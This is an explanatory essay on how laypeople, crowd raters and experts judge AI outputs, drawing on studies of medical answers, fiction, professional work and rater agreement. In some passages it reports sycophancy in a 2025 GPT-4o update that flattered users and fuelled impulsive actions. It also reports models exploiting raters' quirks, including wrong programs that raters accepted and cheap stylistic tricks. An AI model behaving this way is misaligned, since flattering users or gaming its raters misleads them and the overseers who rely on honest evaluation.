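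The two groups had no questions in common. The physicians didn't rate trustworthiness, and the laypeople didn't rate accuracy, so the study can't show how well they would have judged it. Both samples were also small, with five physicians, mostly still in specialist training, and ten laypeople with an average age of about 25. The researchers acknowledge that this limits how far the results apply elsewhere. The study does suggest that asking laypeople whether they trust a medical answer is a poor substitute for asking a physician whether it is correct.

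### Law, programming and mathematics

There is less evidence for other technical subjects. Xu and colleagues had only one expert in law and one in technology and computing. The law expert preferred GPT-3's answer to a popular human-written one in nine of ten comparisons, and the computing expert did so in six of ten. No crowd raters judged the same pairs, so these results can't show what difference legal or technical knowledge made.

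The value of subject knowledge probably depends on how easily a rater can test an answer. A rater can run a program on a few examples and check the output, but those examples won't reveal a fault that appears only in unusual cases. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, raters accepted nearly half of the wrong programs from a model trained on human approval. With a mathematics problem, a rater can compare the final number with an answer key, but needs to know mathematics to judge whether each step follows. If a tenant asks whether a landlord can keep a deposit, the rater can neither run the answer nor check it against a key.

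### Google's rule on skipping

These differences matter when a company decides which questions a rater may decline. In December 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relayed a TechCrunch report about contractors at the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic who rated Gemini's answers. Under the old guidelines, they were supposed to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. Under the new ones, they were not supposed to skip prompts that needed specialised knowledge, but to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they lacked knowledge of the subject. They could still skip prompts that were missing a lot of information or had harmful content that required a special consent form.

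One contractor objected that raters had skipped tasks so that someone better could do them. Google replied that raters give useful feedback on style, format and other factors as well as content. It said that the ratings don't directly affect its algorithms, but in aggregate help it measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the new wording wouldn't necessarily change Gemini's accuracy, because raters were asked to judge only what they understood.

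The defence is sound for some parts of an answer. A rater who knows no medicine can tell whether a reply about chemotherapy is in the requested language, whether its table displays properly and whether it is rude. She can also tell whether she finds it easy to follow, and a patient's view of that may be more useful than an oncologist's. Google gets none of this information if she skips the task.

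It doesn't cover truthfulness, which Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area* lists among the factors these contractors assessed. It also doesn't cover completeness, since a rater can't exclude a missing part from her rating if she doesn't know it's missing.

Telling raters to rate what they understand is also a weaker safeguard than it seems, because a rater can understand a claim without noticing that she doesn't know whether it is true. When she sees an unfamiliar drug name, she knows that she lacks the knowledge to judge. But anyone can understand the sentence "The income limit for a couple is 24,000 dollars a year", so she may think she can rate it even if she doesn't know the actual limit.

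The effect of the new rule depends on what Google did with the notes. If raters said they lacked the knowledge and Google ignored their accuracy scores but kept their format scores, the rule may have done little harm. If the form produced one overall score, a fluent, well-formatted answer could score well without anyone having checked its content. Even if Google uses the scores only to measure Gemini, they can still mislead the company about which version gives better answers.

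GlobalLogic did employ people with advanced education. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) quotes a Guardian report that the company paid generalist raters from 16 dollars an hour and "super raters" from 21. According to a Wired report excerpted on Slashdot, super raters needed a master's degree or a doctorate, and typically included writers, teachers and people from creative fields. They may well read and write better than most people, but a doctorate in literature doesn't prepare a rater to judge whether a drug dose is safe. To use its raters' knowledge, a company has to match each question to someone who knows the subject, which the old skipping rule did crudely.

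## Judging whether an output serves its purpose

A developer could correct the income limit in answer B, add the deadline and still have an answer that fails the woman who asked. Suppose she asks on 30 October, the day before the deadline. The reply explains the eligibility rules accurately in six paragraphs and puts the link to the application form at the end. She stops reading halfway, so she doesn't reach the link and misses the deadline. The same reply might be ideal for a charity worker who asked the same question while preparing a leaflet.

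A rater who didn't ask the question has to infer who probably asked it, what that person will do next, and what they need from the answer to do it. The wording and any earlier messages give clues. Project Lily's contractors have to write a one-sentence summary of what the user wanted before they compare replies. If that summary is wrong, careful scoring won't correct the judgement. Even an expert can guess wrong by assuming that the user wants what a professional would want.

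### Patients and physicians

In *Between Knowledge and Care*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) studied how 21 people with type 2 diabetes in northern China used chatbots, and collected 784 questions the patients reported asking. Seven endocrinologists then scored four models' answers to a selection of such questions on accuracy, safety, clarity, completeness and whether they gave the patient something to do.

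Chen and colleagues argue that patients judge how the exchange went, while physicians judge what could happen if someone followed the advice. Patients often asked about doses without realising that their other illnesses or medicines could change the answer. A reply that is right for most people with diabetes can be wrong for the person who asked. Polished wording also makes the reply sound more authoritative than its content justifies, an effect Chen and colleagues call the "fluency illusion".

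But some patients used a chatbot to work out what to ask in a short appointment, rather than for treatment. A partial explanation of a drug could serve that purpose well. A physician who scores the explanation as if the patient will act on it alone is applying a stricter standard, which is also reasonable, because some patients will.

The patients gave chatbots 8.1 out of 10 for general satisfaction but only 5.6 for personalisation and 5.1 for psychological support. The physicians also found emotional support weak. Because the patients rated chatbots in general, from memory, while the physicians rated particular answers, the study can't show how often the two groups would disagree about the same reply.

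### Trained readers and general readers

Fiction is harder to judge, because there is no dose or deadline to check and a story's purpose lies largely in its effect on a reader. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared two kinds of reader. The 28 trained readers came from leading American creative writing programmes, and nearly all had or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) degree. The 516 general readers had been to college and came from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants.

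The trained readers also wrote the human texts. Each text imitated one of 50 well-known authors, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie, in up to 450 words. The writer received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style and a summary of the passage's plot. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. Readers, who never judged their own work, then saw a human and an AI excerpt side by side, without knowing which was which, and chose the better written one.

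The researchers report the results as odds ratios, here the odds that the AI excerpt wins divided by the odds that the human one wins. A ratio of 1 means no preference. If readers choose the AI excerpt 26.5% of the time, its odds are 0.265/0.735, or 0.36, and the human excerpt's odds are 0.735/0.265, or 2.77. The odds ratio is then 0.36/2.77, or 0.13, which is the figure for the trained readers. An odds ratio makes a preference look more lopsided than a percentage does, so the table gives both. The percentages for the prompted models are calculated from the odds ratios.

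| Judgements of writing quality | Trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted models: odds ratio | 0.13 | 1.82 |
| Prompted models: AI excerpt chosen | 27% | 57% |
| Prompted models: kappa | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuned models: odds ratio | 1.87 | 5.42 |
| Fine-tuned models: AI excerpt chosen | 58% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned models: kappa | 0.67 | 0.12 |

With the prompted models, the trained readers preferred the human-written excerpts, while the general readers as a group leaned towards the AI ones. The trained readers also agreed moderately well with one another about which excerpt was better, but the general readers agreed little more than they would by chance.

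Some of the general readers' disagreement may come from hurried reading. The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, but most people need several minutes to read two 450-word excerpts. The researchers also required a written explanation for each choice and removed anyone who used AI to write it, which should have excluded the least serious participants.

A stated purpose and an example to compare with changed what general readers chose, but did not make them choose as the trained readers did. When the researchers showed general readers the author's original passage and asked which excerpt came closer to its style, their preference for the AI excerpts disappeared (odds ratio 1.06). The trained readers still strongly preferred the human excerpts (odds ratio 0.16).

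*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) analyses the reasons given by the trained readers and by 131 lay judges. These reasons suggest that the two groups were looking for different things. The lay judges mostly praised writing that flowed well and was easy to follow. When they mentioned emotional impact, they seldom said how the text achieved it. The trained readers discussed the narrator's point of view, what the imagery contributed and whether the emotion was earned, and they usually quoted lines as evidence.

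Whether long sentences are a fault depends on what the passage is for. One lay judge complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for very long sentences. The complaint doesn't show that the imitation failed. But readers who judged quality saw only the two excerpts, and someone who just wants a readable page can reasonably object to such sentences.

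### What fine-tuning took away

Chakrabarty and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further, on the complete works of 30 of the authors, all living, making a separate version for each. Trained readers now preferred the AI excerpts too, though by a smaller margin than general readers did.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that the preferences of trained readers and lay judges almost converged after the models were fine-tuned. They took a majority vote of three trained readers or five lay judges on each pair of texts. With the prompted models, trained readers preferred the human text in 82.7% of pairs and lay judges in 44.0%, a gap of 38.7 points. After fine-tuning, trained readers preferred the AI text in 62.2% of pairs and lay judges in 68.9%, a gap of 6.7 points that was not statistically significant.

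That small gap is six pairs out of 90. The larger group of general readers gives a better estimate. In that group, fine-tuning shrank the gap in individual choices from about 31 points to 12, which was still statistically significant.

Before fine-tuning, the trained readers seem to have relied partly on clichés and other features of style. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran the excerpts through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, which flagged 97% of those from prompted models and 3% of those from fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, trained readers were much less likely to choose an excerpt with a high detection score, although nobody had told them that any text came from a machine. General readers showed no such aversion. The density of clichés explained about 16% of the trained readers' aversion, and three measured features of style together explained about 25%. After fine-tuning,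 the contribution of clichés was too small to distinguish from zero.

One interpretation is that the trained readers had learned to recognise common features of AI writing, such as stock phrases and overly ornate language, and could not judge as reliably when those features were absent. Some of them feared this was true. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers after revealing which excerpts were AI-generated, and many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing. One worried that she had been "looking primarily for just readability" and had picked the easier text over the more original one.

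The trained readers' agreement suggests the opposite, since their kappa rose from 0.41 to 0.67 after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning had removed everything they could judge by, they would have started guessing and agreement would have fallen. They evidently still saw differences between the excerpts, and mostly the same ones. Clichés are also faults in human writing, so a reader who marks them down is judging quality, even if clichés also happen to reveal machine text. It is more plausible that the trained readers' old cues were sound but specific to the faults of particular models. Experts who have learned to spot the weaknesses of one generation of models may therefore need to learn new cues for the next.

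The evidence for the reversal is narrower than the number of votes suggests. Each fine-tuned model wrote only one excerpt, so all the comparisons involve just 30 AI texts. The human writers were imitating someone else for 75 dollars an excerpt rather than writing their own best work. The trained readers came from the same sort of programme as the writers, so they may share a taste that other literary professionals don't.

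### Cheap effects and sophisticated taste

In Astral Codex Ten's *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes*, the blogger Scott Alexander explains why untrained readers would like what trained readers find stale. He builds on an analysis of stories by the AI model R1 by another blogger, Nostalgebraist, who noticed that R1 crammed its fiction with "eyeball kicks", flashy phrases that impress a reader at once. In one AI-written example, a jar of laughter shatters and the sound pools on the floorboards like amber.

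A model can produce such phrases easily by memorising a few dozen literary-sounding words, such as "echo" and "whisper", and repeatedly attaching something abstract to something concrete. Alexander thinks R1 probably learned to do this because its raters had little training, and a limited model under pressure to please them found a few tricks that worked. He describes bad taste as effects that are easy to produce, work well on untrained audiences and become so common that experienced people tire of them.

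Alexander gives no evidence about how the model was trained, so this part is conjecture. But it fits the finding that general readers, unlike trained ones, did not penalise text with a recognisable AI style. It also fits a New York Times quiz, cited by Chakrabarty and colleagues, in which more than 86,000 readers compared AI and human passages and 54% preferred the AI ones.

Alexander's account also implies that ordinary comparisons can miss the fault. He sees little wrong with many of these phrases on their own, but objects to seeing one every few sentences. A rater who compares two short stories may see a trick once and enjoy it, while someone who uses the chatbot every day sees it constantly. Experts may notice the repetition sooner simply because they have read more. A developer could show raters a dozen outputs from the same model together and ask whether they would want to read another.

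But Alexander doubts that sophisticated taste should be the standard. His small children love rainbows, sparkles and a song called "Choo Choo Train", and he suspects that his daughter gets more joy from the song than he has ever had from anything. He likes ornamented buildings with dragons on the roof and doesn't consider that a character flaw. He argues that if artists gave up every easy way of pleasing people, and then every moderately difficult one, almost everyone would find almost everything ugly, apart from a few works that a few connoisseurs could enjoy.

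Alexander also imagines a superintelligence that finds even the greatest human art too easy and admires only a sphere that looks featureless to people but has tiny variations in its texture. Nobody would feel obliged to give up human art for such spheres, so he asks why the preferences of human experts should bind everyone else. The usual reply is that refined art gives a higher pleasure to those who can appreciate it. He is sceptical, partly because people with refined taste spend so much time criticising each other's art.

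His doubt is strongest where the user doesn't care about literary standards. A parent who asks a chatbot for a bedtime story for a two-year-old wants smiling animals, and a rater who marks the story down for being sugary has misjudged its purpose. His doubt is weaker where users will become experienced readers of AI text, because someone who finds the jar of laughter charming in the first week may agree with the experts by the tenth.

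### Judging against a brief

*How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of this dispute by defining taste more narrowly, as the ability to tell good from bad by craft, coherence and appropriateness to the brief (the instructions that say what the work is for). Raters for its test, TasteBench, from the company Chance AI, must ignore popularity. A brief may also name a period or a social setting, so a poster in the style of the year 2000 could be wrong for a minimalist app of the 2020s.

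A brief lets a rater judge whether ornament suits the job, rather than whether ornament is good in general. But the standard is then the purpose of whoever wrote the brief. Raters can also easily disagree about its terms, such as what counts as bold when it asks for a bold cover.

The pilot did not show that the definition works in practice. Three experts compared 250 pairs of posters, brand designs, books and technical materials. A program that always chose the first item would have scored 95.6%, because the better item usually came first, and one that looked for telltale words in the filenames would have scored 91.2%. Wu and colleagues found these faults themselves and built a tool that balances the positions. Even with the positions shuffled, all five AI models they tested got every book, brand and technology pair right. The experts had agreed unanimously on those pairs, which were too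 easy to separate a good judge from a mediocre one. The pilot also did not test any judgements tied to a period or a setting, which would have been the most direct evidence about fitness for purpose.

### Working documents

Documents made for work often have a clearer purpose. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of whether AI can produce what professionals produce, such as legal documents, slide decks and spreadsheets. The tasks span 44 occupations and come from people with at least four years' experience in the job, and 14 on average. For the 220 tasks OpenAI published, other professionals in the same occupation read the request and its reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a human, and justified their rankings in detail. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, far longer than the few minutes many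 crowd raters spend.

Graders agreed 71% of the time, with half credit when one declared a tie and the other picked a winner. Chance alone would produce at least 50%, so the graders were well short of consensus even though they had shared instructions, relevant experience and plenty of time.

The graders' reasons had as much to do with usefulness as with accuracy. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they didn't follow the instructions. Outputs from Gemini and Grok often lacked a promised file or ignored the data supplied. GPT-5 made relatively few accuracy errors and lost mainly because of poor formatting. But Claude Opus 4.1, which was better at layout and visual design, had the best overall result, with graders rating 47.6% of its work as good as the human's or better.

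This ranking may reflect a sound judgement of purpose, because a consultant can't show a client slides with text running off the page. It may also reflect what is easiest to see, since a grader notices a clumsy layout at once but has to redo a calculation to find that it is wrong. The results are consistent with both explanations.

Work that loses a comparison can still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other professionals to review cases in which GPT-5 had lost to the human. In 23% of these ratings, the second professional thought GPT-5's work was better. In about 29%, they judged it bad or catastrophic. Around 3% were in the catastrophic category, which covers harmful mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis. In most of the rest, they found the work usable but weaker than the human's. Such work might suit a manager who needs an adequate draft by noon but not one who needs the best possible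 report.

GDPval's graders had an advantage over raters of chatbot conversations because the requests spelled out what the client wanted. Professionals rated 89% of the tasks as well specified. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data and how to format the result, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context. People often have to work out missing context in their jobs, and so does anyone judging the result.

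*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) applies the more commercial standard of whether a paying client would accept the work. It reports that the best AI agent met this standard in only 2.5% of freelance projects. Eight months later, the best model reached 16.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

An architecture project in the index shows how much technical skill this judgement can require. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a building, but the 3D model it delivered was flawed. A rater who looked only at the picture might have approved the work. To find the flaws, a rater had to open the model in the right software and inspect its geometry, as a client who wanted to use it eventually would.

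Other failures are visible only to a rater who has read the source material. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a test in which models had to complete projects using thousands of emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts. Weaker models overlooked relevant files or produced unusable results. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that they could find only by combining several sources. A report with such a gap can look complete, so a rater who hasn't read the sources has no reason to mark it down.

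The graders in these tests were still standing in for a client. The research group Epoch AI needed no stand-in because it judged models on its own recurring work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, by the standards it sets for its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models averaged 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Epoch's staff know what a chart or a research plan is for because they will use it. However, their verdict reflects Epoch's needs, and another employer might accept less.

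### The GPT-4o update

People who judge an answer to their own question know its purpose, but they may judge it too soon. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as exploiting the quirks of human evaluators to look better without being better.

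Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests, which generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of people using the old one. The users seemed to like the new version. But some of OpenAI's own testers reported that the model felt "slightly off", and several were concerned about its tone and style. These testers were experienced model designers who knew the company's written principles for ChatGPT's behaviour, not subject experts. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and OpenAI had no test for it at that stage.

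Some of OpenAI's testers had a vague sense that something was wrong with an update that users liked. The company released it anyway, and later described the decision as "the wrong call". The programmer Willison (2025) thinks the biggest mistake in the episode was trusting the A/B tests and automated evaluations over the testers.

The GPT-4o update also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company had earlier written that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (*Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025, as reproduced on its forum).

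The users who clicked thumbs-up probably did like the replies. Someone who is furious with her sister and asks for help with a message may sincerely like a reply that takes her side. But she rates how well the reply serves her at that moment, before she can know whether she will regret sending the message, and her sister's opinion isn't counted. The testers judged on behalf of OpenAI, which wanted the model to follow its principles, and to some extent on behalf of users' longer-term interests. Those two purposes coincided here, but a company also has reasons to want users to come back, and a tester who served that purpose might have welcomed the flattery.

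OpenAI responded by promising to give testers' impressions more weight and to block a release over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. One episode is weak evidence that testers' unease should be trusted in general. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had felt that a model was slightly off when nothing was wrong, so it is hard to say how many good updates such a rule would delay for each bad one it stops.

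## How far experts agree with one another

Developers who distrust users' first impressions can use an expert's judgments as the standard, either by writing gold items from the expert's answers or by grading crowd raters on how often they match the expert. But the result may depend on which expert they choose. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians and the paper's author each labelled the same 50 outputs from medical AI. The author agreed almost perfectly with one clinician (kappa 0.88), but the two clinicians agreed only moderately with each other (0.47). A job candidate who gave the same answers as the author would have scored very well on a test marked by the first clinician, but probably much worse on one marked by the second.

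### Psychiatrists and mental health

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists with 4 to 13 years of clinical experience score 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, hallucinations and ADHD. The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and practising together, then worked alone. They scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, with a written description of every score on the screen.

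The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between replies rather than from differences between raters or from inconsistency. Values below 0.40 usually count as poor. The psychiatrists' ICC ranged from 0.09 for boundaries (how clearly the reply explains the chatbot's limits and when to see a professional) to 0.30 for active listening.

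The experts disagreed most about some of the most dangerous situations. Their scores differed from the group's mean by an average of about 0.60 points for replies that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and 0.46 points for replies about ADHD. The difference is statistically significant but only about 0.14 points.

Jafari and colleagues interviewed the psychiatrists afterwards and concluded that they followed different clinical philosophies. Psychiatrist A first considered whether a reply could hurt someone, and was fairly lenient if it couldn't. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the person would seek help, so a safe but cold reply could still fail. Psychiatrist C stressed that a reply suited to one culture might be wrong for another, and gave the lowest scores overall.

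The scores for boundaries are the best evidence for this explanation. C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, and explained that a reply deserved a high score only if it reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that A gave a 4. Careless mistakes would not produce such a regular pattern.

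The disagreement may not be entirely philosophical, and a better scale might have reduced it. The written scale reserves a 4 for replies that clearly state the chatbot's role, and describes a 2 as having no disclaimer and overstepping into diagnosis or treatment. A reply that recommends a doctor but never mentions being an AI fits neither description, so the psychiatrists had to decide for themselves which fault counted more.

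Some of the disagreement may also come from some raters being consistently stricter than others, which this version of the ICC counts as disagreement. The paper treats C's high scores on the two harm scales as a sign that C saw more danger, but the rubric defines a 5 on the severity scale as no foreseeable harm, so C's outlook is less clear than the paper suggests. The study also had only one psychiatrist for each philosophy, so it can't separate a school of thought from a personal habit. Jafari and colleagues call the study an existence proof that other panels need to replicate.

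### Physicians and missing information

For HealthBench, a test of health chatbots that OpenAI released in 2025, a much larger group of 186 physicians judged whether replies met particular criteria, usually with two physicians to a case. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of 29,511 cases. They judged that the criterion was met 77% of the time. Two people answering at random at that rate would disagree in about 35% of cases, so the physicians' kappa is roughly 0.36.

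Differences in strictness between physicians explain little of this disagreement. The physician's identity accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven unusual physicians barely changed the disagreement rate. Replacing the strictest or most lenient physicians would therefore do little to reduce disagreement.

Missing information mattered more. Another group of physicians had sorted many of the conversations by type of uncertainty. When a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases. When medicine had no settled answer, they disagreed in 13.4%, almost the same as the 13.2% for conversations with no uncertainty. Perhaps physicians can agree that a reply should admit the evidence is unsettled. But if someone asks for a safe dose of a painkiller without saying who it is for, one physician may picture an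 adult and another a child. A psychiatrist in Jafari and colleagues' study described the same problem: "I might imagine a different person than you do."

Adding the missing facts would reduce disagreement only somewhat, since the type of uncertainty explains about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Some of the rest may come from individual physicians being inconsistent, but nobody knows how much because no physician judged the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examining borderline breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

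Physicians also disagree about how explicit a reply must be. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese test that follows HealthBench's method, reports substantial but uneven agreement between two groups of physicians. The replies that were difficult to judge were often broadly plausible but left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care.

### Agreement depends on the question

The same experts can agree well on one quality of an answer and poorly on another. In Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, ten physicians marked AI answers to 200 questions with reference answers to consult, and could abstain if they lacked the expertise. Three professionals assessed a maternal health chatbot in *MATRI* (2026). In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), five experts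 scored diagnoses and prescriptions by doctors and AI models. Two experts rated emotional support in *What Users Cannot See* (2026).

| Experts | Highest agreement | Lowest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ten physicians | Correctness: 0.61 | Difficulty of the question: 0.21 |
| Three maternal health professionals | Correctness: 0.45 | Communication: 0.14 |
| Five experts in Chinese medicine | Western diagnosis: 0.76 | How to take the medicine: 0.37 |
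| Two experts on emotional support | Soothing: 0.80 | Endorsing: 0.40 |
| Three psychiatrists | Active listening: 0.30 | Boundaries: 0.09 |

The studies used different statistics, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The figures for Chinese medicine also needed converting. The paper gives 0.940 and 0.748, but these describe the average of five experts' scores, and averaging cancels out some of their differences. For five raters, the reliability of one expert is:

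single = average / (5 - 4 × average)

The conversion turns 0.940 into 0.76 and 0.748 into 0.37. Even with these lower figures, the experts agreed far more about diagnoses than the psychiatrists did about anything.

Experts seem to agree most when they can check a fact or compare with a reference answer, and less about tone. But in a sample of 60 replies, they also agreed well about an emotional quality, how soothing each reply was. Low agreement about one quality is therefore not a reason to dismiss expert ratings of the others.

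Agreement is similar in law. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), law students, law graduates and lawyers attended a training session on the EU's AI Act, then judged whether technical documents complied with it. Their agreement was 0.65 on Krippendorff's alpha, which the researchers consider too low for strong conclusions.

### Two types of reader

Experts can also agree because they have similar tastes. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) combined five datasets in which 101 people had judged 1,471 stories and synopses by AI models and human writers. They measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length, range of vocabulary and changes in emotional tone. For each reader, they trained a program to predict which of two texts that reader preferred. They then grouped the readers by the features their programs relied on and found two types.

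Surface-focused readers, who were mostly laypeople, gave weight to sentence structure, vocabulary and ease of reading. In one dataset, the AI texts they tended to prefer had longer and more complex sentences but still scored as easier to read on a standard formula. Holistic readers, who were mostly critics and professional writers, gave more weight to how themes developed, sentence rhythm, rhetorical variety and shifts in emotion. The human texts they preferred were usually less cheerful and varied more in mood. Literature students fell into both groups. This would be consistent with people acquiring the holistic readers' taste through training, but people who already have that taste may also be more likely to study literature.

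Business students preferred the AI text in 58% of comparisons, literature students in 23%, and two groups of critics and writers in 13% and 2%. Each group read different texts, so these figures don't measure the difference in taste. The business students compared a small model's film synopses with those of average writers, while one group of experts compared AI stories with stories from *The New Yorker*.

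The two types may partly reflect the same problem. A program can rely only on features that vary among the texts a reader saw, so people who read the same collection tend to appear similar. The study still gives a plausible reason why experts can agree fairly well with one another, as trained readers of fiction have, without sharing the public's standard. A developer who hires critics gets more consistent ratings of the qualities critics care about.

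### Four kinds of response

Agreement also means little if raters wouldn't give the same verdict twice. Ghafouri and colleagues checked raters' consistency in two existing datasets, neither of which relied on experts. In one, PRISM, participants scored chatbot replies out of 100. The researchers found 44 cases in which a participant's two scores for the same reply to the same message differed by at least 15 points.

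| Kind of response | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no real opinion | A routine greeting, scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference: the rater forms an opinion on the spot | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact: the score reflects confusion or inattention | A reply that only repeated the user's message, scored 47 and 1 | 4 |
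| Genuine preference, here one that hasn't settled | A reply agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 | 1 |

The single case in the last row doesn't mean genuine preferences are rare, because most people with a settled opinion would give similar scores both times and so would never enter this sample. The researchers also sorted the cases by judgement, based partly on whether they could imagine anyone having a preference about the content.

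Four proposed tests check whether a rater is consistent. Asking the same question on different occasions can reveal non-attitudes, which are answers given without a real opinion behind them. Rewording a question without changing its meaning can reveal constructed preferences, which raters form in response to how the question is asked. Reversing the order of two answers catches raters who favour the first or the last. Comparing a rater's ratings of different items that involve the same value shows whether they form a coherent position.

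The researchers tried the rewording test on PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various requests. They compared each rater's scores for three pairs of requests that meant the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of comparisons, the two scores were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. The evidence is narrow, though, because it rests on three pairs that one researcher judged to be equivalent.

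None of these tests detects raters who understand a criterion differently. Suppose someone who has just lost her job asks about help with heating bills. Raters who take "helpful" to mean informative would consistently choose a reply that explains the eligibility rules, those who take it to mean supportive would choose one that sympathises and reassures her, and those who take it to mean actionable would choose one that gives the deadline and a link to the form. To discover the difference, a developer has to interview raters about what they think the word means, or check whether groups of raters respond differently to particular items.

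### What happens without the inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out the less consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests in PluriHarms and moved average scores about 13 points out of 100 towards greater harm.

The second figure is the gap between the average scores of the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters. If the halves are the same size, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

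In simulated panels of five raters, 17 verdicts reversed when the researchers used only the more consistent half of the raters, but 11 also reversed when they used only the less consistent half. Some of the reversals therefore probably come from using different people rather than better ones.

The measure of inconsistency is also debatable. It compares how much a person's scores vary within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random sets of their ratings. But requests on the same theme can differ greatly in how dangerous they are, so a rater with the skill to tell a mild request from a serious one will look less consistent than a rater who gives both the same score.

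If the measure captures unreliable judgement, developers can't easily screen for it when hiring, because age, education, politics and personality explained almost none of the differences in how consistent raters were.

### Error, interpretation and values

When two raters disagree, one of them may be wrong. Suppose two benefits officials disagree about whether an answer on the heating benefit is acceptable, because one hasn't noticed that it gives an outdated income limit. She will change her verdict once she sees the current figure. Better raters and more time help with this kind of disagreement, and so do more votes if the mistakes are random.

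The officials may instead have noticed the same things but answered different questions. One approves the answer because it states the rules correctly, and the other rejects it because it doesn't explain how to apply. More knowledgeable officials could disagree in the same way, so the developer needs to ask a better question, for example by requesting separate scores for accuracy and for clear next steps. If the raters have imagined different users, the question can also state who is asking and why. If raters have no opinion, the developer should let them report that, or drop the question.

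Finally, the officials may agree about what the answer contains and what the question means, but want different things from a chatbot. One might think it should encourage everyone who might qualify to apply, while the other thinks it should only explain the rules. Better raters or a better question won't settle that, so the developer has to choose a policy, let users choose, or treat both answers as acceptable.

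Raters often can't say that more than one answer is acceptable, because many rating tasks make them pick one winner. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of when Malaysia became independent. Someone may reasonably answer 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when it joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. The researchers had 20 Malaysians judge three answers to each prompt, with three people per prompt, and let them accept as many answers as they liked. For 79% of 107 prompts, at least two answers were each accepted by a majority.

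That percentage is weaker evidence of shared views than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had accepted the same share at random, about 80% of prompts would have passed the same test. It does show that people often find more than one answer acceptable, so forcing them to choose one can create disagreement where there was little.

Experts' disagreement can help a developer find the difficult cases. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), subject experts classifying texts agreed 93% of the time on texts that language models agreed about, but only 60% of the time on texts the models disagreed about. Crowd workers agreed less than experts even on the easier texts. A crowd rater who disagrees with the experts on an easy text has probably made a mistake, but disagreement is much weaker evidence of poor judgement when the experts themselves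 are divided.

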